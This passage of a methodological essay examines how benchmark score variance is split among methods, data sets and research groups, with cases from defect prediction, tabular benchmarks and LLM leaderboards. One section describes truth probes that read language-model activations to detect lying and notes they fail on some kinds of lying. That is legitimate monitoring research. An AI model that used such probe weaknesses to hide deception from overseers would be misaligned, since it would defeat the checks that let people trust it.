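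Dening and colleagues make the opposite mistake with calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The method, tuning criterion and data-set features together explained 70.9% of the variance in their calibration score, and they conclude that calibration is fundamentally a property of the model. But one of those features is the proportion of subjects whose event was never observed, and their paper shows that a high proportion makes calibration look better than it is. Some of the 70.9% therefore comes from the data sets.

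In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The benchmark explained 43.1% of the variance in the scores, the contributor who submitted the model 8.6% and the model's architecture 4.2%. They treat the benchmark's share as predictable differences in difficulty, which an analyst can remove by adjusting the scores. This adjustment would raise the contributor's share to about 15% and the architecture's to about 7%, without changing how the models compare.

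### What the interaction shows

The interaction determines whether a ranking is likely to hold on other data sets. In the example of A and B, it accounts for only 0.27% of the variation, but that is twice the methods' share, so A's lead depends heavily on which data sets are in the table. If A led by one point on all three data sets, we would have no reason to expect B to win on similar problems.

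An unrepresentative collection biases a comparison only if methods and data sets interact, meaning that one method's advantage over another varies between problems. Differences in difficulty alone cannot cause this bias.

A large interaction doesn't always mean that the winner differs between data sets. If method A's advantages on three data sets are 1, 5 and 9 points, the interaction sum of squares is 16, but A wins on all three. If its advantages are 2, 2 and −1, the sum of squares is only 3, but A loses on the third. Readers need the individual advantages to tell whether the interaction reverses the order or only changes the size of the lead.

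When each method has only one run per data set, the interaction between method and data set also includes noise. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured this noise on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. Resampling the training and test examples changed the scores most, and random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance. The total variance was of the same order as the improvements researchers were publishing. A method may therefore seem to suit a data set only because one split or one set of starting weights was favourable.

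#### Prediction and calibration in TabReliBench

Zhao and colleagues used enough splits to estimate this noise. They ran each model on five random splits of every data set, with at most 10,000 examples per split, and averaged the five scores. The expected size of the interaction in such averages is proportional to

$$\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{S},$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the lasting interaction between models and data sets, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance due to the particular split and $S$ is the number of splits. The variation between splits gives an estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which the researchers used to remove the noise from the interaction's share. The table shows the results for the foundation models, using 160 data sets for classification and 81 for regression.

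| Score | Interaction share | Share without split noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.28% | 2.13% |
| Brier score (squared error of the predicted probabilities) | 1.63% | 1.60% |
| Calibration error of the top prediction | 11.29% | 8.78% |
| Calibration error averaged over classes | 10.94% | 8.52% |
| R² in regression | 4.50% | 3.81% |
| Coverage error in regression | 27.82% | 19.90% |
| Coverage error in the worst subgroup | 25.96% | 4.90% |

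Coverage error is the difference between 90% and the share of true values that fall inside a model's 90% prediction intervals. The researchers used one part of the test data to find the worst subgroup, the one with the lowest coverage, and measured that subgroup's coverage error in another part.

The models' predictions were mostly good or bad on the same data sets, but which models were better calibrated depended more on the data set. For coverage in the worst subgroup, most of the apparent interaction between model and data set was noise from the splits, so a model that led on one split would often lose that lead on another. The correction for this noise is incomplete, because the five splits reuse the same examples and an unusual sample can affect all of them.

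Like the methods' shares, these interaction shares depend on how much the data sets differ, so the share for coverage error could be high partly because the data sets differ less in coverage than in accuracy. Some models can also be better than others even when the interaction share is small. On the Brier score, where the interaction share is only 1.63%, TabPFN-3.5 had a mean rank of 3.8 among 16 models (95% interval 3.4 to 4.2), while TabPFNv2 had a mean rank of 8.3 (7.8 to 8.7).

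The shares also changed when Zhao and colleagues added five conventional models: one based on Bayesian trees, two versions of XGBoost and two versions of RealMLP, a neural network. Data sets still accounted for the largest share of the variation in classification scores, but in regression the methods and the interaction accounted for noticeably more than before.

The median scores suggest that methods explain a larger share of the scores in regression than in classification because XGBoost did poorly in regression. In classification, the conventional models had median accuracies of 88.0% to 89.3%, close to those of the foundation models. In regression, the foundation models had median R² values of at least 0.86, while XGBoost reached only 0.57 with fixed settings and 0.74 with tuning. XGBoost may have been at a disadvantage because it had to predict 199 points of the distribution of possible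 values in at most 256 training rounds. The larger share in regression is therefore only weak evidence that the choice between well-configured methods matters more there.

#### Repeated runs in ReasonBENCH

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) applied a more detailed breakdown to language models. One experiment tested ten reasoning strategies, such as searching through several possible solutions, on one small model. The other compared 12 models using the same simple prompt. Both used six tasks, including number puzzles, programming and sonnets, with 30 runs planned for each strategy or model on each task.

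The researchers analysed the scores on individual questions, adding factors in a fixed order: the main effects of task and system (a strategy or model), their interaction, question difficulty, the interaction between system and question, the run, and the amount of text generated.

| Part of the variance | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All measured factors | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| of which differences between runs | 1.2% | 0.6% |
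| of which amount of text generated | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Unexplained | 24.8% | 26.7% |

Question difficulty and the two kinds of interaction accounted for most of the explained variance. The amount of text came last in the order, so its share includes only what the other factors left unexplained. The 5.7% for strategies could be higher in a different order, because some strategies generate far more text than others.

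A single run may not be enough to compare systems, even though differences between runs explain only a small share of the variance. A system with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly will get different questions right in each run, but its average score will vary much less. Differences on individual questions count as unexplained variance, and only a change in the run's average counts as a difference between runs. On a set of questions about several documents, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of runs, so a single run could easily have put them in the wrong order.

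Potatmitis and colleagues report the main effects of task and system as one combined share, so the breakdown does not show how much systems explain on their own. But average scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.45 across strategies and from 0.23 to 0.76 across models, so the choice of strategy or model clearly mattered in both experiments.

The number puzzles show again that how much scores vary depends on which methods are compared. Average scores on this task ranged from 0 to 0.96 across models but only from 0.004 to 0.21 across strategies. Of all the tasks, this one separated the models best and the strategies worst, perhaps because the small model used for all the strategies was too weak to solve many puzzles.

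### Leaving data sets out of a regression

Data-set effects cancel in paired comparisons, but researchers can still get misleading results if they leave these effects out of a regression. If someone pools the six scores of A and B and fits a model with method as the only predictor, the estimated difference is still one point. But the model treats the whole gap between easy and hard data sets as random noise, so the standard error rises from 1.0 to 13.7.

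In the version where A leads by exactly one point on every data set, the regression without data-set effects also has a standard error of 13.7, so it would find no evidence of a difference. If the spread stayed the same, it would need about 2,300 data sets to detect a one-point lead at two standard errors, compared with 12 for the original example with data-set effects included. In Demšar's C4.5 table, leaving out data-set effects would reduce the tuned version's lead from 2.8 standard errors to about a quarter of one.

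In a complete table, this mistake affects only the uncertainty. If the methods have been tested on different data sets, the estimated difference may be wrong too.

### Fixed and random data sets

An analyst can treat the data sets in a table as fixed, meaning that they are the only ones of interest, or as random, meaning that they are draws from a larger population. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) makes the same distinction between trials whose participants are the whole population of interest and trials whose participants represent a larger one.

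In the example, A leads B by an average of one point under either assumption. If the data sets are fixed, the only uncertainty is noise within each one, and enough testing could show that A is better on average on these three. If they are random, the standard error is 1.0 and the 95% interval runs from −3.3 to +5.3 points, so the results do not show which method is better in the population of data sets.

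Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, describes the choice as one between two standard deviations, one for the variation among existing effects and one for the uncertainty in predicting a new effect. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a response to his paper, argues that the first is rarely of interest. When researchers want to establish a general law, they may treat even all 50 US states as part of a larger hypothetical population. The same applies to a study that uses every data set in a repository to decide which method people should use elsewhere.

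Treating only the difficulty of the data sets as random is not enough to support a conclusion about new ones. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024), which concerns programs that tune the settings of learning methods, gives a typical model:

$$y=\mu+v_{\text{algorithm}}+v_{\text{benchmark}}+\varepsilon .$$

The benchmark effects are draws from a normal distribution, but each one shifts every method's score on a data set by the same amount. They cancel when every method is scored on every data set, so the standard error of A's lead is 1.0 whether they are fixed or random. The uncertainty about new data sets comes from the interaction between method and data set, which is part of the error term $\varepsilon$ when each method has only one score on each data set.

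With repeated runs, the interaction needs its own random term. Suppose someone runs both methods ten times on each of the three data sets and gets the same scores every time. A model without this term treats the 60 scores as having independent errors, and the standard error falls from 1.0 to 0.19. A's lead then seems highly significant, although there are still only three data sets and A still loses on one. Adding the term brings the standard error back to 1.0.

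Zhao and colleagues include this term in the model they use to separate lasting interactions from noise. Dening and colleagues leave it out, although they have up to three scores per method on each data set, one for each tuning criterion. Their model includes only the part of the interaction that the four measured features can explain, so it may understate the uncertainty about how the methods would compare on new data sets.

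A model can treat data sets as random even if they were not randomly sampled. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) treats benchmarks as draws from a probability distribution and assumes they are representative of the problems the algorithms will have to solve. If that assumption is wrong, the model will estimate the average advantage in the wrong population, even if it includes a random interaction.

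## When methods are tested on different data sets

Each team chooses its own methods and data sets, so pooling published studies usually produces an incomplete score table, in which some methods have no score on some data sets. A method's average score then depends partly on how easy its data sets were.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of methods A and B, nobody had run A on the third data set or B on the first.

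| Data set | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | – |
| 2 | 80 | 78 |
| 3 | – | 61 |
| **Mean** | 87.5 | 69.5 |

A's average is 18 points higher than B's, although A leads by only 2 points on the one data set where both have a score. If A has scores on the data sets in $D_A$ and B on those in $D_B$, the difference between their averages is

$$\bar y_A-\bar y_B=(b_A-b_B)+(\bar a_{D_A}-\bar a_{D_B})+(\bar c_A-\bar c_B),$$

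where $b$ is a method effect, $\bar a$ an average data-set effect and $\bar c$ an average interaction. With the effects from the complete table, the three terms are 1, 16.75 and 0.25 points, so A owes almost its whole lead to easier data sets. In a complete table, the middle term is zero.

Two factors are confounded if they vary together in the data, so that an analyst cannot tell their effects apart. In this table, method and data set are partly confounded, and data set 2 provides the only direct comparison of the methods. Without that row, method and data set would be completely confounded. A would have 95 on one data set and B would have 61 on another, and the 34-point gap could be due to the methods, the data sets or both. More test examples would make both scores more precise, but would not show how much of the gap was due to each.

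Two methods that share no data set can sometimes be compared through a third method. If A beats C by 3 points on one data set and C beats B by 2 points on another, a model without interactions between method and data set gives A a 5-point lead over B. This assumes that each lead would be the same on the other data set, and an incomplete table often has too few scores to check that assumption.

### Which factor gets the shared variation

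When two factors are confounded, either of them could explain some of the same variation in scores. The most common form of analysis of variance adds the factors to the model one at a time and credits each with the variation it removes at that step:

$$SS(\text{factor})=RSS(\text{earlier factors})-RSS(\text{earlier factors and this one}).$$

Here $RSS$ is the residual sum of squares, the variation that a model leaves unexplained. The factor that enters first is assigned all the variation it can explain, including any that a later factor could have explained equally well.

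The four scores above have a total sum of squares of 581. Method alone leaves 257 of this unexplained, data set alone leaves 2, and the two together fit the four scores exactly.

| Factor | Share if entered first | Share if entered second |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 55.8% | 0.3% |
| Data set | 99.7% | 44.2% |

For the same scores, the method's share depends almost entirely on the order. The order makes no difference in a complete table with the same number of scores in every cell.

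Someone comparing methods should enter the data sets first, so that method is credited only with the difference on data set 2, where A and B each lie one point from their mean. Ranking the two factors by what each adds after the other would be a mistake, because it would assign 0.3% to method and 44.2% to data set but leave out the remaining 55%, which they share.

A factor's sum of squares can also be larger when the factor enters the model later. In an example from *Unbalanced 2 x 2 Factorial Designs and the Interaction Effect*, one factor has a sum of squares of 35 if it enters first and 590 if it enters second. In a benchmark, this could happen if the better method was tested on the harder data sets. Their difficulty would offset part of the method's lead in the raw averages, and the full lead would appear only after an adjustment for difficulty.

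Al-Sarraj and Forkman (2023) show in *Notes on correctness of p-values when analyzing experiments using SAS and R* that the order can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. In their example, six female and nine male animals each ate one of three diets, and the question is whether the sexes gained different amounts of weight. Half the females but only a third of the males ate the diet with the highest average gain. The leads in the table are calculated from their data.

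| Analysis | Lead of the females | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sex entered before diet | 2.9 | 0.009 |
| Sex entered after diet | 1.7 | 0.083 |
| All three diets weighted equally | 0.7 | 0.49 |

Each analysis weights the diets differently, so each measures a different thing. The first row compares the animals on the diets they happened to eat, and the last compares the sexes in a population where every diet is equally common. Anyone comparing methods on an incomplete benchmark has the same choice about how to weight the data sets.

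### The dispute over software defect prediction

Software defect prediction uses measurements of program code to predict which parts contain faults, so that testers know where to look. The best-known claim based on an incomplete score table comes from this field. In *Researcher Bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) investigated why published results disagreed so much. They collected 600 results from 42 studies, published between 2000 and 2010, that described their experiments in enough detail.

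The studies had used different performance scores, so the researchers converted every result to the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$MCC=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of faulty and fault-free parts that the predictor classified correctly, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $FN$ is the number of missed faults. A perfect predictor scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The 600 results ranged from −0.50 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.31.

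They then classified each result by four factors:

- the research group, of which there were 23, formed by linking people who had written papers together
- the data-set family, of which there were 24, covering 87 data sets
- the input metrics, meaning the kind of measurement, such as the size of the code or its history of changes
- the type of method, such as decision trees or regression

Data from NASA projects supplied 58.5% of the results and data from the programming tool Eclipse another 21%, while seven of the families supplied one result each. About 85% of the results used only static metrics, which describe the code as it stands.

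The researchers first analysed each factor alone and then entered all four into a joint model, in decreasing order of their individual shares.

| Factor | Share alone | Share in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Data set | 31.0% | 11.2% |
| Input metrics | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Method | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Interaction of group and method | – | 6.6% |
| Interaction of group and data set | – | 1.0% |
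| Unexplained | – | 43.6% |

They concluded from the second column that "it matters more who does the work than what is done". They estimated that research groups accounted for about twenty-five times as much variation as methods did, and suggested that groups differ in expertise and unintentionally favour certain results. They saw little point in further studies of the usual kind until the field had dealt with this. They recommended better reporting, joint studies by several groups, and blind analysis, in which researchers analyse results without knowing which method produced them.

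Research group entered the model first because it explained 31.01% of the variation on its own, while data set explained 31.00%. The factor entered first receives all the variation the two share, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points determined the split. Together they explain 42.2%. If data set had entered first, it would have received 31.0% and research group the remaining 11.2%. About 20% of the variation could therefore go to either factor.

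The ratio of twenty-five also depends on the order of the factors, because it compares the first of the four with the last. When each factor is analysed alone, group still explains about four times as much as method. Chance accounts for little of this difference. With 600 results, group would explain about 3.7% on its own if the 23 groups differed only at random, and method would explain about 1.2% if its eight types did.

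Shepperd and colleagues made a better argument when they removed research group from the joint model and the explained share fell from about 56% to 35%. This drop counts only what the other factors could not explain, although it presumably includes the 7.6 points from the two interactions with group. Something that differed between groups was therefore related to the results even after allowing for the recorded data, metrics and methods. But the difference could be in tuning, data cleaning or the choice of data sets within a family, none of which need involve bias.

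#### The re-analysis

Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) obtained the data and argued in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"* that the apparent effect of the research group had more to do with groups reusing the same data sets and metrics. They used Cramér's V to measure how closely the factors were associated. It is 0 if two factors are unrelated and 1 if one fully determines the other.

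| Pair of factors | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| Group and metrics | 0.65 |
| Group and data set | 0.56 |
| Metrics and data set | 0.55 |
| Group and method | 0.54 |
| Data set and method | 0.34 |
| Metrics and method | 0.21 |

With this many groups and data sets, V between group and data set would be about 0.2 by chance even if every result had a random data set. The observed value, 0.56, is far higher. Thirteen of the 23 groups had used only one data-set family, and nine of these had used only NASA data. For these 13 groups, nobody can tell from a group's own results whether its scores reflect the group or the data.

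The association between group and method is 0.54, almost as strong as the one between group and data set, so groups also tended to have favourite methods. Entering group first therefore also removed variation that would otherwise have been attributed to method, which helps to explain why method's share fell from 8.2% to 1.3%.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then fitted the model to 1,000 random resamples of the data, using all 24 orders of the four factors. Group and data set each had a large share when entered early and a smaller one when entered late, and whichever of the two came first looked more important.

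Two of these critics later found a more extreme case while studying which properties of code are associated with faults. Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Hassan (2018), in *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on Defect Models*, fitted a regression to data from Eclipse with five closely related measurements. The number of lines of code accounted for 97.55% of the explained variation when it entered the model first and 1.75% when it entered last. When it entered last, another count of lines entered first and accounted for 93.12%. The model predicted faults equally well both times, with an AUC of 0.80, so nobody could have told from its accuracy that the explanation was arbitrary.

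To remove the confounding with data sets, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues kept only the 126 results on Eclipse. Group and metrics were still too closely associated to go into one model, so they fitted one model with group and method and another with metrics and method. The second model fitted better, and metrics had a larger share in it than group had in the first.

#### The reply and what the two subsets show

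In *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) objected that the Eclipse results made up only 21% of the data and came from only seven of the 23 groups. They repeated the analysis on the 351 NASA results, which came from 14 groups and all used the same kind of metrics.

| Results used | Factors in the model | Group | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
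| Eclipse, re-analysis | Group, method | 12.4% | – | 12.0% |
| Eclipse, re-analysis | Metrics, method | – | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Eclipse, reply | Group, metrics, method | 3.6% | 17.8% | 2.4% |
| NASA, reply | Group, method | 21.2% | – | 4.9% |

The critics report partial shares, which divide a factor's sum of squares by that sum plus the unexplained part. This makes their figures higher than ordinary shares, so they are not directly comparable with the figures in the reply.

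The Eclipse results do not support the original slogan. In the critics' model with group and method, the two explain almost equal shares. In the reply's figures, group explains slightly more than method, but metrics explain about five times as much as group, and the choice of metrics is part of "what is done".

The NASA results are the best evidence for an effect of research group, because differences among them cannot come from choosing between NASA and Eclipse or between kinds of metrics. However, the NASA family contains about a dozen data sets, and some may be easier than others. If one group used mainly the easy ones and another mainly the hard ones, the difference in their results would count as an effect of group. So would any difference caused by how each group cleaned the data, whose quality other researchers had criticised.

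The reply accepts that the order of entry affects how the model divides the shared variation, and that group probably stands in for many other things. It also argues that confounding matters less for categories than for continuous measurements, and that confounded factors cannot improve a model's fit. The point about fit is correct but irrelevant, because the dispute was about how to divide the variation the factors explained together, not how much they explained.

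One side showed that the scores in the 600 results were related to research group, and the other showed that a large part of this relation could not be separated from the choice of data and metrics. Neither finding supports the claim that the choice of method hardly matters. A method can have a useful advantage even when the choice of method explains only a small share of the variation in scores, and the eight types of method were so broad that any differences within a type counted as unexplained variation.

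Ghotra, McIntosh and Hassan (2015) addressed the question more directly in *Revisiting the Impact of Classification Techniques on the Performance of Defect Prediction* by applying one procedure to a cleaned version of the NASA data and to open-source projects from the PROMISE repository. On both, the methods fell into clearly separate groups of better and worse performers. One team did all the work, so differences between research teams cannot have produced the result.

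### What 600 results can show about interaction

Shepperd and colleagues also reasoned that if some methods worked well only on certain data, the interaction between method and data set should be important. This interaction was not significant in their main analysis, so they inferred that the small share of variance explained by the choice of method was not due to different methods suiting different problems.

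Their data were too sparse to show this. The 23 groups, 24 data-set families, seven kinds of metrics and eight types of method can be combined in 23 × 24 × 7 × 8 = 30,912 ways. The 600 results cover at most 600 of these combinations, or 1.9%.

Empty cells do no harm if the filled ones form the right pattern. To estimate the interaction between two methods and two data sets, an analyst needs all four scores, because the interaction is a difference between two advantages:

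$$(y_{1A}-y_{1B})-(y_{2A}-y_{2B}).$$

The calculation requires all four scores. If different groups produced them, the result may also reflect differences between the groups. Neither the 13 groups that used only one data-set family nor the seven families with a single result could supply all four.

The data could do little to separate the effects of group and data set. In a complete table, the interaction between 23 groups and 24 data-set families would have 22 × 23 = 506 degrees of freedom, but in the joint model it had two. The main effect of data set had 20 degrees of freedom instead of 23, because some differences between data-set families coincided exactly with differences between groups.

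The results were also very noisy. The joint model left unexplained variation with a standard deviation of about 0.13 in the Matthews coefficient. Suppose that A beats B by 0.1 on one data set and trails by 0.1 on another. This interaction of 0.2 would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between them. With one result for each of the four combinations of method and data set, its standard error is 0.27, so a test would nearly always miss it. With ten independent results for each combination, the standard error would be 0.08, and a test would usually find it.

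Knowing that most cells were empty, Shepperd and colleagues repeated the analysis on denser parts of the data, such as the results for NASA or Eclipse alone. Research group still accounted for 5 to 60 times as much variation as method. These repeat analyses are a useful check on the effect of group, but an analysis restricted to one data-set family can't measure the interaction between method and family.

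### Truth probes: running every method on every data set

Running every method on every data set, which statisticians call a crossed design, removes the confounding between methods and data sets. A study of language models illustrates this benefit and the other confounding that can remain.

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A truth probe is a simple model that predicts from these numbers whether a statement is true, for example to detect when the language model is lying. Most truth probes are linear. They multiply the activations $a$ by a fixed list of weights $v$ and add up the products, and a higher sum $v^{\top}a$ means the statement is more likely to be true.

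Several papers had introduced algorithms for building probes, and three of them also supplied their own data sets. A reader comparing the published accuracies could not tell whether one algorithm was better or its data sets were easier. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) collected eight algorithms and 18 data sets from this literature and ran every combination on one model, Llama-2-13b-chat. It did this at ten layers, the stages of the model's computation from which the probes take activations. This gave 8 × 18 × 10 = 1,440 probes, each tested on all 18 data sets, for a total of 25,920 evaluations.

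The data sets differ in content and form:

| Source paper | Data sets | Typical material |
|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Latent Knowledge* | 8 | Questions with two choices, such as whether a film review is positive |
| *Representation Engineering* | 5 | Multiple-choice questions, followed by a phrase about how plausible the answer is |
| *The Geometry of Truth* | 5 | Short statements, such as that a city is in a certain country |

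To allow for differences in difficulty, the study divided each probe's accuracy on a data set by that of the best probe trained on the same data set. It called the result recovered accuracy and capped it at 100%. Of the probes from the middle and later layers, 36% had an average recovered accuracy above 80%. This measure can make weak probes look good on data sets where even the best probe does poorly. If the best probe is right 62% of the time on two-way questions, random guessing has a recovered accuracy of 81%.

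The algorithms differed little in performance, except for one that did markedly worse on new data sets. Differences between training sets followed a clearer pattern. When the study grouped the data sets by how well probes transferred between them, the groups matched the three papers the data sets came from. Probes trained on the two-choice questions generally transferred best, although the best single training set consisted of statements that joined two claims about cities.

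The crossed design separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the data set, but data sets from the same paper share both a style of question and the wording around it, and the design can't separate the effects of those two. The study suggests that some probes had adapted to the position in the text where the answer becomes clear, and the extra phrase in one group of data sets changes that position. Putting the same questions into all three formats would show whether content or wording causes the clusters. Until someone does this, the 18 data sets provide less evidence about how probes will do on new material than 18 unrelated ones would. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for a newer model transferred well between several kinds of truth but failed on some new kinds of lying.

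Most true statements are also things that people are likely to write, so a probe may detect likelihood instead of truth. The study therefore tested its probes on questions whose false answers sound likely, such as common misconceptions. Of the probes that recovered more than 80%, 94.6% detected something beyond likelihood. In a comment on the study, a researcher who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth* described another solution, which uses negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China". The correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 for one set of these statements and −0.89 for another. Probes often still worked on them, which would not have been possible if the probes had detected only likelihood.

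#### Comparing probes that have different training sets

Ranking the probes was still a problem even with every score available, because a probe naturally does well on the data set it was trained on. Suppose two probes have the following recovered accuracies, and data set 1 is unusually hard to transfer to.

| Data set | Probe P, trained on 1 | Probe Q, trained on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
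| 2 | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 84% |
| Mean of all four | 86% | 82% |
| Mean without the probe's own training set | 82% | 76% |
| Mean of data sets 3 and 4 | 80% | 84% |

Probe P has a better overall mean than probe Q because P trained on the data set that is hardest for other probes. Leaving out each probe's own training set doesn't solve the problem, because this removes a hard data set from P's mean and an easier one from Q's, so the two means cover different data sets. Q is better on the data sets that neither probe trained on.

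The study used this last comparison for every pair of probes. Two probes with different training sets were compared on 16 data sets, and two with the same training set were compared on 17. The overall winner, the probe that won the most pairs, takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. It was trained on questions about the topics of encyclopedia entries and recovered 92.8% on average.

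Each pairwise comparison is fair in the sense that it tests both probes on the same new data sets. The number of wins is harder to interpret, because different pairs are compared on slightly different data sets. P could beat Q, Q could beat R, and R could beat P.

The study chose the best probe on one part of the examples and reported its accuracy on another, so luck on the first part did not inflate the result. But both parts came from the same 18 data sets, and a probe that happened to suit those data sets would score well on both. The reported 92.8% may therefore overestimate the probe's accuracy on new data sets.

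### Contributors to a language-model leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues also examine how much of the variation in leaderboard scores depends on who did the work. Their analysis includes the benchmark, the contributor, the architecture and the deployment type, which covers choices such as whether a model is tuned for chat. The contributor factor combines the account that submitted the model with whether the model, and the one it was built from, are still available.

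Unlike the defect studies, this leaderboard runs every model on the same six benchmarks, so easier data sets cannot explain why some contributors score higher. The analysis also estimates all the factors at once, so the results do not depend on the order in which factors are entered.

Contributor and architecture are still partly confounded, because contributors choose which architectures to work with. The study covers about 4,000 models from 878 contributors, or roughly five each, and distinguishes 119 architectures. With 61 deployment types and six benchmarks, there are about 38 million possible combinations, of which fewer than one in a thousand has a score. The researchers therefore treat the estimates of complex interactions as descriptive only.

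When factors overlap this much, their shares depend on what else the model contains, even without an order of entry.

| Model | Contributor | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| All interactions, and the size of the language model | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| No interactions | 13.8% | 10.1% |

Contributor explains more than architecture each time, but the difference ranges from about a quarter more to twice as much. In another estimate, the 95% interval was 3% to 13% for contributor and 2% to 10% for architecture. The evidence that contributor explains more is therefore weaker than the consistent order suggests. The interaction of contributor, architecture and deployment type accounted for a further 8.0%. Many of these combinations probably contain only one or two models, so this figure may mostly reflect differences between individual models.

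Hardy and colleagues interpret the contributor's share more cautiously than the research group's share was interpreted in the defect study. They describe it as a mixture of training data, computing power, tuning and other things the leaderboard does not record, and warn against reading it as the causal effect of a person. In a separate analysis of the abilities underlying the scores, which allowed for model size and deployment type, the contributor accounted for only 3.0% of the variation. To find out how much of the contributor's share is skill, several contributors would have to train the same base model with the same data and computing budget, like the joint studies that Shepperd and colleagues recommended for defect prediction.

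## Choosing data sets for a fairer comparison

Researchers can prevent some of these distortions before they run any method. This takes time and often leaves them with fewer data sets, but later analysis cannot supply results for kinds of problems missing from the collection.

### Inclusion rules fixed in advance

Researchers can plan a comparison of learning methods like a clinical trial, with data sets as the patients and methods as the treatments. Doctors who test a drug write down beforehand which patients qualify, how many they will enrol and which outcome will decide the result. They also report why anyone left the trial.

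A protocol for a fairer comparison starts by defining the target population of problems, including how common each kind is. It lists the sources the researchers will search and gives an inclusion rule that anyone can apply without running the methods, such as a range of data set sizes. It also sets the number of data sets, the main score and what happens if a method crashes. The researchers date the protocol, apply the rule and give a reason for every data set they reject.

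Using a rule to pick data sets before the methods run prevents selective choice. In the earlier example, a researcher who reported the best four of ten data sets gave one of two equally good methods an apparent lead of 3.6 points. If a rule had picked the four in advance, the expected lead would have been zero. But a rule cannot correct a biased source. If public repositories hold few bank records, any collection that a rule selects from them will also hold few.

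A strict rule can exclude most candidate data sets. For TabArena, Erickson and colleagues gathered 1,053 data sets from 13 earlier benchmark studies, and two of them checked by hand whether each was a realistic problem that practitioners would want to solve. Only 51 passed. Using all 1,053 would have made the standard error about 4.5 times smaller if they had all been suitable and independent. But many were unsuitable, so the larger collection would have given a precise estimate of something other than performance on realistic problems.

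*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of errors that let test information into training, used a much looser rule. It took all active two-class data sets on OpenML with at least 100 rows and two features, and added some from PMLB and another package. Removing duplicates left 2,288 data sets, of which 2,047 could be processed automatically. Such a mechanical rule leaves little room to choose data sets that favour a result, but the collection still depends on what people happened to upload.

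Some researchers now fix their whole analysis in advance. *The norm, not the labels* (2026) compares neural networks that predict mechanical stress. Before each of four runs, the researchers wrote a dated document listing the settings, scores and decision criteria, and stated that they would consider either outcome publishable. When they compared two networks over three random seeds, they counted a difference only if it exceeded both 10% and twice its standard error.

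Choosing data sets in advance protects less against bias if the researchers already know how the methods perform. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which compares ways of instructing a language model, fixed its candidate benchmarks and the rule for admitting them before its third study. It acknowledges that the researchers had already seen the results of the first two studies, so they knew which pattern to expect. Neither paper measures how much bias the advance planning removed. The case for such planning in machine learning rests mainly on reasoning and on experience in other sciences.

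### Random and stratified drawing

If more data sets satisfy the rule than researchers can run, they can list them all and draw some at random. They can also stratify the draw by dividing the list into groups, such as small and large tables, and drawing from each group in proportion to its share of the target population.

Let $W_h$ be the share of stratum $h$, $\Delta_h$ the average advantage in it and $\sigma_h^2$ the variance of the advantage within it. For $n$ data sets, the variance of the mean advantage is

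$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_h W_h\sigma_h^2+\sum_h W_h(\Delta_h-\Delta)^2\Big]$$

under a simple random draw. A stratified draw removes the second sum, because the number of data sets from each stratum no longer depends on luck.

In the earlier population, A trails by 1 point on small tables (80% of problems) and leads by 3 points on large ones. If the advantage also has a standard deviation of 2 points within each group, a simple random draw of 20 data sets estimates A's average advantage with a standard error of 0.57 points. Drawing exactly 16 small tables and four large ones reduces the standard error to 0.45, which a simple random draw would need 33 data sets to match. If A's average advantage were the same in both groups, stratifying this way would not reduce the standard error.

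It is hard to know which properties to stratify by. In *Sample Bias Effect on Meta-Learning*, Dos Reis and Lorena trained a model to predict, from a data set's properties, the best accuracy anyone had achieved on it. They randomly split 169 OpenML data sets into two parts, three times. In one split, the model's average error was 0.047 on the part it was developed on but 0.082 on the other. To find the cause, they compared the random samples' ratio of examples to variables, class balance and number of classes, but found no clear difference, so stratifying by these three properties would probably not have helped.

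A random draw also supports conclusions only about the list, as Salzberg said of the UCI repository.

### One data set per family

Drawing one data set from each family or source prevents any one of them from dominating the average. It also avoids overstating the sample size, since related data sets provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

*The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) presents an archive that shows how quickly families of related problems grow. The archive contains 133 problems in which a method has to classify several parallel series, such as the signals from a motion sensor. Of these, 39 come from seven repositories of physical rehabilitation exercises. One repository contains recordings of 11 people doing three exercises and supplies six of the problems, because each exercise appears once with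 two classes and once with four.

Keeping one data set per repository would reduce rehabilitation's share from 29% to 7%, but it would also discard some information. If the advantages within a repository have a correlation of 0.5, averaging within each repository and then across the seven gives as much information as about 11 independent data sets, compared with seven if researchers keep only one from each. Averaging is therefore better when researchers have enough computing power to run every data set easily. Either way, they have to define a family before they see the scores, for example as all data sets that share a source or any of the same people.

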